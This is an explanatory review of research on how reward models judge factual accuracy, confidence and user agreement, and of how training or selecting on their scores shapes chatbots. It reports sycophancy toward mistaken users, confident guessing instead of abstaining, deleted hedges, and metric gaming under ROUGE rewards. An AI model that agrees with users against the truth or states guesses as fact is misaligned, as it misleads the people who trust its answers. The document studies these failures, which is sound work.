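Reward models are either classifiers or generative models. A classifier is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for each response. A generative reward model, such as an LLM judge, writes its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning, and either scores each response separately or picks the best of several.

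### The Factuality questions in RewardBench 2

The benchmark by Malik and colleagues has 475 questions that test factual accuracy, taken from real conversations between people and chatbots. Nine language models answered them, sometimes normally and sometimes under a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was the most accurate, and dropped the roughly 30% of questions on which it disagreed with GPT-4o.

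One question asks for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One wrong answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. Another gives each side at least four innings in a Test match, but a side bats at most twice.

The 21 leading reward models listed in the 2025 results scored between 67.4% and 87.2% on Factuality, with a median of 76.2%. Guessing would score 25%. The table shows seven of these models, with their maths scores for comparison.

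| Reward model | Type | Factuality | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | Generative | 87.2% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | Classifier | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 82.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 reward model (70 billion) | Classifier | 81.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative | 73.3% | 75.0% |
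| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Newer versions have since replaced the Claude and Gemini models in the table, and they may judge better.

Malik and colleagues also built versions of the test that each used only one kind of wrong answer. Reward models did worst when all the errors were ones that language models had made without being told to. Errors made on instruction may be more blatant, as the bat-smacking bonus suggests, and the instruction may also change the writing in ways that a reward model can detect. Natural errors are often ones that many language models make, including the one from which the reward model was built.

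Wrong labels could also explain part of the difference. GPT-4o and Claude labeled the answers for accuracy, and they are more likely to overlook an error they would have made themselves. The final benchmark contains somewhat more induced errors than natural ones. Most other tests use only inserted errors, so they probably overstate how well reward models detect natural ones.

### Wrong labels among the Factuality questions

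Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, which included 380 of these Factuality questions. They ran six purpose-built reward models and 108 general language models on the benchmarks.

Psychologists use item response theory to analyse exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers are models, and the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with a question's label is

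$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models agree with the label with a probability of about c, and the strongest with a probability of about d.

Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker models do, which puts d close to 1, and with a wrong label less often, which puts d close to 0. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the formula to each question twice, with d = 1 and with d = 0, and flagged the question if d = 0 explained the models' answers better.

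This flagged 874 questions, about 5% of the total. As a check, GPT-5.4 evaluated the labels using other models' arguments for and against them. It classified 81% of the flagged labels as wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand.

The method cannot distinguish a wrong label from a mistake that strong models share. It flagged six of 165 science questions that experts had written and checked, apparently because the better models had all chosen the same plausible wrong answer. This is a concern for a test of factual accuracy, and GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes.

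Among the Factuality questions, the method flagged 37 of 380, or 9.7%. Land and Bikel don't calculate how much this lowers the scores, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Let e be the share of flagged labels, g the share of these that a reward model agrees with, and A its measured accuracy. Its accuracy on the remaining questions is then

$$\frac{A - eg}{1-e}$$

Most of the reward models agreed with about 38% of the flagged labels across the benchmarks that compare responses. At that rate, the median score of 76.2% corresponds to about 80% on the unflagged questions, so doubtful labels lower a typical reward model's score by about four points. A reward model that got every unflagged question right and agreed with none of the flagged labels would score about 90%, and the best score in the table is already 87.2%.

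Skywork-Reward-V2 is an exception because it agreed with 78% of the flagged labels. By the same formula, its score of 84.6% corresponds to about 85%, and its lead over the median falls from 8.4 points to 5. The agreement may be high because its training data included some of the benchmark questions or because its developers tuned it to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not check because the training data isn't public, and they treat the result as a warning sign, not proof. The estimate is also rough because most of these benchmarks compare two responses, so a guess agrees with the label more often than it would with four responses.

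Some disputed labels are correct for a developer who wants to reward only accuracy. One Factuality prompt asks for ten flashcards on genetics and related subjects. The answer labelled as correct is more accurate but ignores the flashcard format. Another answer follows the format but describes GenBank, a database of gene sequences, as software for assembling them. None of the 108 general models picked the labelled answer. They were instructed to consider both accuracy and whether a response did what the user asked, and Land and Bikel class the question as a matter of opinion.

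### When the wrong answer has the better style

RM-Bench, another benchmark in the audit, varies facts and style separately. According to Land and Bikel, GPT-4o writes the correct response to each chat question, and a language model inserts factual errors into it to make the wrong one. Both responses come in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response has the fuller style in easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in normal comparisons, and the plainer style in hard comparisons.

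Suppose the correct fact adds k to a response's reward and the fuller style adds s. The correct response then leads by

$$k+s \ \text{(easy)}, \qquad k \ \text{(normal)}, \qquad k-s \ \text{(hard)}$$

If s is larger than k, the reward model gets the hard comparisons wrong even though it gets all the others right.

An average over the three levels doesn't show how much style affects a reward model's choices. Of 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, 14 scored between 66% and 71% on RM-Bench as a whole, which also covers maths, code and safety. Guessing would score 50%. A reward model could score 68% by getting 90% of easy comparisons right, 70% of normal ones and 45% of hard ones, or by getting 68% right at every level, in which case style would have no effect.

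The audit flagged 32% of the labels in RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, compared with 15% in the easy ones and 13% in the normal ones. The hard rate is higher mainly because the concise responses are often too short to be useful. Across all seven benchmarks, the audit lists 27 comparisons on which every general model disagreed with the label, and 15 of them are hard chat comparisons from RM-Bench.

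One of these prompts asks for a Java program that decides whether a number is a power of three. The response labelled as correct describes a trick for doing this in one sentence and contains no code. The other response has a complete, working program, but its explanation gives 1,162,261,467 as 3 to the power of 20 instead of 19. Land and Bikel call the label wrong, and nearly any programmer would choose the working program despite the false statement in its explanation.

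A judge may choose the program because the longer response contains something the user asked for, rather than because of its style. A low score on hard comparisons can therefore reflect both a bias toward formatting and a reasonable preference for complete answers. The effect on accuracy is much the same in both cases, because the false statement lowers the response's score less than the extra content raises it. The normal comparisons are a cleaner test of whether a reward model detects the error at all.

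### One false statement in a long response

The responses in most of these tests are fairly short. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) made minimal pairs of up to 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 English words. They had Gemini 2.5 answer each of 100 prompts at eight lengths, starting at 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o then wrote a false statement to fit a particular place in the response. Each pair consists of two copies of the response, one with the false statement inserted and one with a similar true statement in the same place.

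The number of places rose with the length, one for every 1,000 tokens. Including a parallel test with harmful statements, there were 7,200 pairs, which is the number one would expect if each pair contains a single error:

$$2 \times 100 \times (1+2+\dots+8) = 7{,}200$$

The test compared an older Skywork classifier with GPT-4o as a generative reward model. GPT-4o did relatively well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as the responses got longer. It was also more likely to miss an error in the middle of a response than one near the beginning or end. Language models often use material in the middle of a long text less effectively, whatever the task.

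The classifier's accuracy depended much less on length but strongly on the error's position, and it was highest when the error came towards the end. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because each training text starts with the prompt, which is the same for both responses in a pair, so the classifier learns to detect differences in the later part.

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two scores, so an error could lower the score less in a long response than in a short one even if accuracy remains stable. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4o wrote the false statements it later had to detect, which may have helped it.

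Generative reward models can also miss a small error because their scales are coarse. When they score responses separately, they often give two of them the same score, so one false statement may not change the score at all. On the main part of the benchmark, which covers general quality, GPT-4o got 60.9% when it chose the best response directly but 41.1% when it scored each one separately. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1%. Huang and colleagues counted ties as mistakes, which explains much of the drop.

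Training models specifically to judge responses did not solve this. Three generative models trained mostly to compare two responses gave no usable answer in 8% to 69% of cases when they had to choose among four.

### Why reward models miss errors

A reward model may score a false response too highly because it hasn't learned the fact, because checking the claim takes more than a single pass over the text, or because the response's other qualities outweigh the error in the score. These causes need different remedies, and some of the results help distinguish them.

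In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained classifiers from language models of different sizes on the same preference pairs, then tested them on held-out pairs and on RewardBench 2. The benchmark's Focus questions test whether a response stays on topic and need little factual knowledge. The last column gives results for a different training method, which uses the score at every token.

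| Language model | Held-back pairs | Focus | Factuality | Factuality, every-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.5% | 30.3% | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 90.3% | 75.6% | 40.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 93.2% | 80.8% | 67.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 93.5% | 91.1% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 92.6% | 87.5% | 59.8% | 60.0% |

**A reward model can agree with most preference labels and still do badly on factual questions.** The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agrees with 90.3% of the labels on held-out pairs, but it picks the accurate answer to factual questions only 40.2% of the time. If it were equally reliable on factual questions, and its three comparisons per question were independent, it would pick the accurate answer about 74% of the time (0.903³ ≈ 0.74).

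Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters adds 32 points on Factuality, compared with 16 on Focus and 3 on the held-back pairs. Larger models know more facts, so this suggests that missing knowledge causes many of the smaller models' mistakes. However, larger models are also better at judging in general, and size mattered less for the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, where going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Factuality by only 5 to 8 points.

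The choice of preference data had a larger effect than that. Malik and colleagues trained five language models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, separately on two collections of preference pairs. All five scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on Factuality with the Tulu collection than with the Skywork collection. Each model started with the same factual knowledge in both cases, so the difference must come from what the preference pairs trained it to reward. The Tulu collection is more than three times as large, but size can't be the whole explanation, because all five models scored higher on Focus with the Skywork collection.

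Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is also hard to explain by missing knowledge. Malik and colleagues had kept only the questions on which Claude named the labelled answer as the most accurate, but when they tested it as a judge of overall quality, it favoured that answer only 73.3% of the time. In the other cases it probably gave more weight to other qualities than to accuracy, though some of the loss may come from ties between its scores or from random variation in its answers.

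There is less evidence that reading the response only once is a major problem. A classifier reads from left to right, and its score comes from the last token. Standard training ignores the scores at earlier tokens, and those scores are close to meaningless. When Nikulkov compared scores halfway through paired responses, standard classifiers picked the better response only 48% to 60% of the time.

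His alternative method trains the score at every token to predict the final one. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K is the final score, it adds two penalties to the usual loss:

$$\alpha\sum_{k<K}(r_k - r_K)^2 + \beta\sum_{k<K}(r_k - r_{k+1})^2$$

The penalty weighted by α keeps every score close to the final score, and the one weighted by β discourages sudden jumps in the score. Halfway through the responses, the 32-billion-parameter model trained this way picks the better one 88.9% of the time, up from 60.1%.

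A reward model's running score can show where an error occurs. Nikulkov gave one model a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, and the score dropped sharply at the wrong number. In another example, the answer to a question about Italy's capital was "Rome, also known as The City of Love", and the false nickname lowered the score. The true nickname, "The Eternal City", also lowered the score at first, but the score then partly recovered. These are single examples, but they show the score responding to the extra words as well as to whether they are true.

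Even so, every-token training hardly changed Factuality scores for the 14-billion, 32-billion and Llama models (last two columns of the table). Even if a reward model can locate the errors it detects, it won't detect an error that contradicts nothing it has learned.

Writing out the reasoning should help a judge more when it can work out the right answer than when it has to recall it. This fits the RewardBench 2 scores, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash are far ahead of the best classifiers in maths but behind them on Factuality. On the maths problems in *Long-form RewardBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%, while the classifiers scored between 65% and 79%. Huang and colleagues attribute this lead to the written reasoning of generative models in general, but the other generative models in their main results scored only 70% to 80%, so the lead may be specific to Gemini.

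Searching for evidence can supply a fact that the judge lacks, but it doesn't make the judge give that fact more weight. In Findeis and colleagues' test, GPT-4o improved nearly as much from writing its own answer first as from searching the web, so it could already produce most of the facts it needed but had not been using them. Search may help more with natural errors, because a judge prone to the same error will repeat it in its own answer and fail to detect it.

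## How scores treat confidence, hedging and agreement

Readers also judge how far to trust a response by its wording. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "I think it's Sydney, but I'm not certain" contain the same error, but the hedged version is less likely to mislead anyone. A good score would favour confidence when an answer is right and hedging when it is wrong, whereas a score that always favours confidence rewards guesses stated as fact.

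### The same answer with a different confidence rating

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on the preference pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each response and explained the 0-to-10 scale in a prompt before the question. They drew the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the numbers were unrelated to the quality of the response. For example, one ordinary answer about how to clean a car ended with "Confidence: 2".

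| Condition | What the reward model compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen and rejected responses, without numbers | Usually favoured the chosen response |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen response with low confidence, rejected response with high confidence | Favoured the rejected response much more often than before |
| Chosen with confidence | The same chosen response with high and with low confidence | Consistently favoured high confidence |
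| Rejected with confidence | The same rejected response with high and with low confidence | Consistently favoured high confidence |

Favouring high confidence in a good response is reasonable, but in the last condition the reward models also favoured it in responses that people had rejected. Every reward model that Leng and colleagues tried had this bias, to varying degrees. The bias was weaker without the prompt explaining the scale, so the prompt probably caused some of it. Also, people may have rejected a response because it was unhelpful or badly written rather than false, and the test doesn't separate these cases.

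### Stated confidence after preference training

Training should teach a policy to state high confidence if doing so earns more reward. Leng and colleagues asked chatbots multiple-choice questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training and were mostly near the top afterwards.

The usual measure of this problem is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

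$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

Leng and colleagues' results are mixed, although they write that ordinary preference training makes calibration worse. For Mistral 7B, calibration error rose on five of six datasets when the model answered without written reasoning, while for Llama 3 8B it fell on four of six. Calibration error can fall simply because the model gets more answers right. If a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. The last column below gives this sum. The figures are for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

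| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| Some prompts ask for confidence, ordinary reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% |
| Some prompts ask for confidence, calibrated reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% |

Ordinary training lowered the calibration error here even though the model became slightly more confident. In the third row, some training prompts asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model's bias could affect the rating directly. The implied confidence then rose to at least 98.8% on all six datasets. On two of them, the figures exactly match those of a model that always answers "10".

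### A reward model that penalises misplaced confidence

The last row of the table uses a reward model that Leng and colleagues had trained further, with a different loss. The usual loss compares the chosen response with the rejected one. Theirs compares each response with itself at two levels of confidence. If c is the chosen response, d is the rejected one, and "high" and "low" are the attached ratings, then

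$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(c,\text{high})-r(c,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(d,\text{low})-r(d,\text{high})\big)$$

The first term rewards high confidence in chosen responses, and the second rewards low confidence in rejected ones. After this training, the reward model favoured low confidence in rejected responses, which reversed the bias. It still distinguished chosen from rejected responses about as well as before.

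The third and fourth rows of the table differ only in the reward model, so they are good evidence that the reward model affects stated confidence. Leng and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, calibration error fell by 6.44 points and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those from ordinary training.

They also tried leaving the reward model alone and adjusting its output during training. The program removes the confidence rating, scores the remaining response, and compares this score r with a running average of recent scores, r̄. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

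$$r + 2\,(r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the score of a response that is 1 above average and subtracts 0.8 from the score of one that is 1 below. When Llama 3 8B answered without written reasoning, this adjustment gave a lower calibration error than the retrained reward model on five of the six datasets.

Neither method checks whether an answer is true. The new loss favors confidence in chosen responses, and the adjusted reward favors it in any response that scores above average. If raters chose a fluent but false answer, both methods would teach the policy to state it with more confidence. They improved calibration here presumably because preferred responses are right more often than rejected ones.

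### Raters and reward models penalise hedging

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, if at all. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched the four sets of preference pairs used to train an open-source OpenAssistant reward model. They looked for hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain it's".

| Share of texts containing | Chosen | Rejected |
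|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Expressions of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the texts raters rejected, although Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favour them. In direct comparisons with texts expressing certainty, raters chose plain texts 9% more often and hedged texts 8% less often. The raters seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty.

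These differences are small, but those in the reward model's scores were large. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, which is far from the rate in the data. The comparison is rough because unfinished sentences are rare in a reward model's training data, so it may score them oddly.

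*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also found that reward models can exaggerate or even reverse human preferences. Superficial features of responses had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences, meaning people slightly disliked them, but +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. Further training on artificial pairs of responses designed to correct these biases reduced the average mismatch with human preferences only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

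Raters may have disliked hedged answers partly because those answers were wrong more often. Zhou and colleagues also had nine chatbots answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty, and 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those expressing certainty. The preference data may follow the same pattern, but the reward model can still learn to penalise the hedge itself, and a policy can delete "I'm not sure" more easily than it can learn the right answer.

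Deleting a hedge also makes readers more likely to rely on an answer. In another experiment, people saw a question about a country's capital and the opening words of a chatbot's reply, and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on hedged replies about 10% of the time, and on both plain replies and those expressing certainty nearly 90% of the time. A reward model that penalises hedges can therefore make people trust wrong answers more, even if it doesn't reward sounding certain.

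This may also help explain Leng and colleagues' results. They compared high and low confidence ratings but never compared the same response with and without a rating, so their test can't distinguish a reward for certainty from a penalty for doubt.

Zhou and colleagues also found the expected pattern in older models. The original GPT-3 and a version trained on human-written examples used more hedges than expressions of certainty. A later version, trained with human preferences, used more expressions of certainty than hedges. The versions also differ in other ways, so preference training may not be the only cause.

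### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A response can also gain approval by agreeing with what the user already believes. Researchers call this sycophancy when the response puts agreement ahead of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 preference pairs on 23 qualities, then used the results to predict which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single quality changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

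They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a common misconception and asked for comment. The reward model scored three kinds of response:

- a bare correction, written by a person, that says the user is wrong without giving details
- a correction that also explains why the user is wrong
- a sycophantic response that argues convincingly for the misconception

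The sycophantic response scored higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

The bare correction is less informative than the sycophantic response as well as less agreeable, so the 95% figure doesn't mean that the reward model nearly always rewards agreement. Adding an explanation to the correction was usually enough to make the truthful response win. If an explanation adds e to the reward, agreement adds a and truth adds t, the sycophantic response beats the bare correction whenever e + a is greater than t. It beats the explained correction only if a is greater than t, assuming that both explanations are equally good.

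That assumption probably favours the truthful side too much. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 sycophantic responses for each misconception and kept the one that scored highest on a related reward model. They describe no such selection for the truthful responses. The sycophantic responses were therefore much more persuasive than a typical chatbot's, though a policy trained against a reward model might learn to write similar ones.

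The 45% figure also depends on how Sharma and colleagues defined difficulty. The hardest misconceptions were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. If the reward model was unreliable on the same facts, it may have scored the sycophantic response higher because it failed to detect the error. It might then have preferred the false response even if the user had stated no opinion. Every prompt in the test includes the user's belief, so the results can't separate a preference for agreement from a failure to detect the error.

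Crowdworkers without internet access had similar trouble when they compared the sycophantic responses with the full corrections. They tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. These crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and someone who believes one might be harder to convince.

More recent analyses suggest that the reward for agreement is smaller and less uniform than the 2023 results might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in three preference collections by how much they validated the user, taking into account whether the user was right. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied. The difference varied between collections and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data could learn to agree with users because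 they are often right, and then also agree when they are wrong.

Training that rewards approval may not be the only cause of sycophantic answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) put a user's belief and a contradictory claim from an apparently reliable source in the same prompt. Models agreed with the source more often than with the user. They also still adopted claims from the prompt when they were no longer acting as the user's assistant. Both results fit the explanation that models treat a user's statement as evidence, though they may give it too much weight.

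### When guessing always pays

Tests with a known right answer avoid the raters' biases, but they can still reward unjustified confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know an answer should guess, because a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. The guess also has to be precise, such as "September 30", because "sometime in autumn" would not earn the point.

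Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most benchmarks would score these answers no lower than "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly. Under this scheme, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better for any p above zero. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs λ points. Answering then earns

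$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

and this is greater than zero only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 9, only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The penalty can also change which model ranks first. Kalai and colleagues describe a Model A that never hallucinates and says when it is uncertain, and a Model B that is otherwise similar but always guesses. Suppose both models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 8 right.

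| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answer only if p is above | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −220 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that makes up 32 answers scores higher. Only a fifth of its guesses are right, so deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer is enough to remove its advantage. The best penalty depends on the use, because a wrong answer about a drug dose does much more harm than one in a pub quiz.

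The same calculation applies to a reward model. Let R be its average score for a right answer, W for a wrong one and A for an abstention. Answering earns more on average if

$$p > \frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

If a right answer scores 3, a wrong one 2 and "I don't know" 1, the confidence threshold for answering is −1, so the policy should guess however small its chance of being right. To make it abstain below 90% confidence, an abstention would have to score 2.9, nine tenths of the way from the wrong answer's score to the right one's. A reward model that barely distinguishes right from wrong but heavily penalizes hedging will score abstentions far too low for this.

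A penalty works as intended only if the model can estimate p. Llama 3 apparently rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 every time on two of Leng and colleagues' datasets. A model that acted on such ratings would answer every question at any finite penalty. The model also needs to know the size of the penalty, because the best decision at λ = 1 can be a serious mistake at λ = 9.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't solve the problem while most of the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing, so they want developers to change how existing benchmarks are scored. They show that guessing is the best strategy for a model trained to do well on benchmarks that reward it, but they don't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from this incentive. Experiments that give models credit for abstaining test the proposed remedy more directly.

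### Wrong answers without a hedge

Recent models still give few signs that an answer may be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, May 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once clearly and once with an essential detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of the cases where the detail was missing. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the clear questions.

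Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedges were more common in wrong answers than in right ones (24.7% compared with 11.1%), but using the wording to tell them apart was only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

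Only 2.1% of the wrong answers expressed certainty with words such as "definitely", and nearly all the other unhedged ones were plain statements or used mild qualifications such as "generally". This resembles the pattern expected from a penalty on hedging, and Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers would trust the plain statements almost as much as explicit claims of certainty.

But the result alone doesn't show that reward models are the cause. Sadi and colleagues measured finished models and made no claims about mechanisms. Their prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and they turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. Kalai and colleagues show that a language model can make errors before any preference training, even if its training text is error-free, because some facts appear too rarely to learn.

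Overconfidence can also arise without a learned reward model. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem in models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. Its proposed correction reduces calibration error by up to nine points while preserving accuracy. If the program gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, the model has the same incentive to guess as a student taking an ordinary exam.

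Leng and colleagues provided better evidence of cause by changing only the reward model and training the same policy again. Their experiment shows that a reward model can make a policy overconfident, but it used small models from 2023 and 2024 and confidence ratings that most chatbots never show.

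## What happens when a model is trained or selected on these scores

A score weakly related to accuracy can still help compare systems, because averaging over many texts cancels much of the unrelated variation. Selection and training don't cancel it, because they favour the highest-scoring responses, which may have scored well because they are accurate or because they are long, fluent or confident.

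### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Best-of-n selection is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a model can write many responses to one prompt. Let s be a response's score and a its accuracy, both measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt. If s and a are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ, then

$$a = \rho\,s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;z$$

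where z is the part of accuracy that the score doesn't detect. Choosing the highest score leaves z at zero on average, so the chosen response has an expected accuracy of

$$E[a] = \rho\, m_n$$

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table shows the change in accuracy in standard deviations.

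| Correlation between score and accuracy | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.41 | +0.71 | +1.30 |
| 0.2 | +0.21 | +0.35 | +0.65 |
| −0.2 | −0.21 | −0.35 | −0.65 |

The positive correlations are close to those Maynez and colleagues found between faithfulness and their entailment score (0.431) or ROUGE-1 (0.197). A negative correlation can occur if the score rewards smoothness and false responses tend to read more smoothly than true ones.

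If the score has a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is expected to score 1.77 standard deviations above the mean but be only 0.35 standard deviations more accurate. In about 36% of cases, it is less accurate than the model's average response. By the same calculation, if assertive wording has a correlation of 0.8 with the score, selection raises assertiveness by 1.41 standard deviations, four times as much as accuracy.

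In this calculation, selection lowers accuracy only if the correlation is negative. Real selection can go wrong in other ways. The correlation that matters is among one model's responses to one prompt, but published figures usually pool texts about many articles. The standard deviation matters too, because selection can't remove a false date that appears in all 16 responses. The correlation also may not hold among the highest-scoring responses, since a response can score highly by using a trick such as the phrase "the document discusses", which raised the scores of several source-checking metrics.

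The correlation between a score and accuracy can change as training changes the policy. A score that measures only fluency can track accuracy as long as the policy's clumsy responses are also its wrong ones. Once every response is fluent, the remaining differences in score may come from confident, invented detail. The correlation can then fall to zero or become negative, even though the scoring method hasn't changed.

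### Training on ROUGE

Before reward models became common, some researchers used ROUGE as the reward. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had their model write two summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article, one by random sampling and one by always taking the most probable next word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower one. A mixed version added the usual training to predict the words of the reference summary.

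Five crowdworkers then rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 0.383 | 0.355 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 0.412 | 0.391 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 0.399 | 0.369 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE scores and the lowest human ratings. Many of the summaries ended in sentence fragments. The guessing formula for ROUGE-1 suggests why. At a score of 0.4, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than a 20% chance of matching the reference, and common words such as "in" and "and" easily reach that. The threshold is only a rough guide for ROUGE-L, which also requires the words to be in the right order.

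The crowdworkers didn't rate faithfulness, but one example shows how little faithfulness affected the reward. The article reports that the racing driver Jenson Button couldn't start the Bahrain Grand Prix, but the summary from the model trained only on ROUGE has him finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg there. That summary's ROUGE-1 score is 0.50, compared with 0.416 and 0.44 for the other two models' summaries. Those also contain false claims, so the example doesn't prove that the ROUGE reward increased the number of errors.

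### ROUGE compared with a learned reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then compared the reward models with ROUGE by using each to select the best of n summaries, with n as high as 2,048. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of human preference, even though ROUGE was computed against a human reference summary that the reward models did not have.

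They also measured how often each score agreed with human labelers about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries came from the same model and described the same post, so this is close to the correlation that selection depends on. If the score and the labelers' preferences are jointly normal, they agree on a share of pairs equal to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The table gives the rate of agreement with a labeler, with the implied correlation in brackets. Every model in the table, including the reward model, has 6.7 billion parameters.

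| Compared with a labeler | Summaries before training on human feedback | Summaries after it |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 56.9% (0.22) | 49.9% (0.00) |
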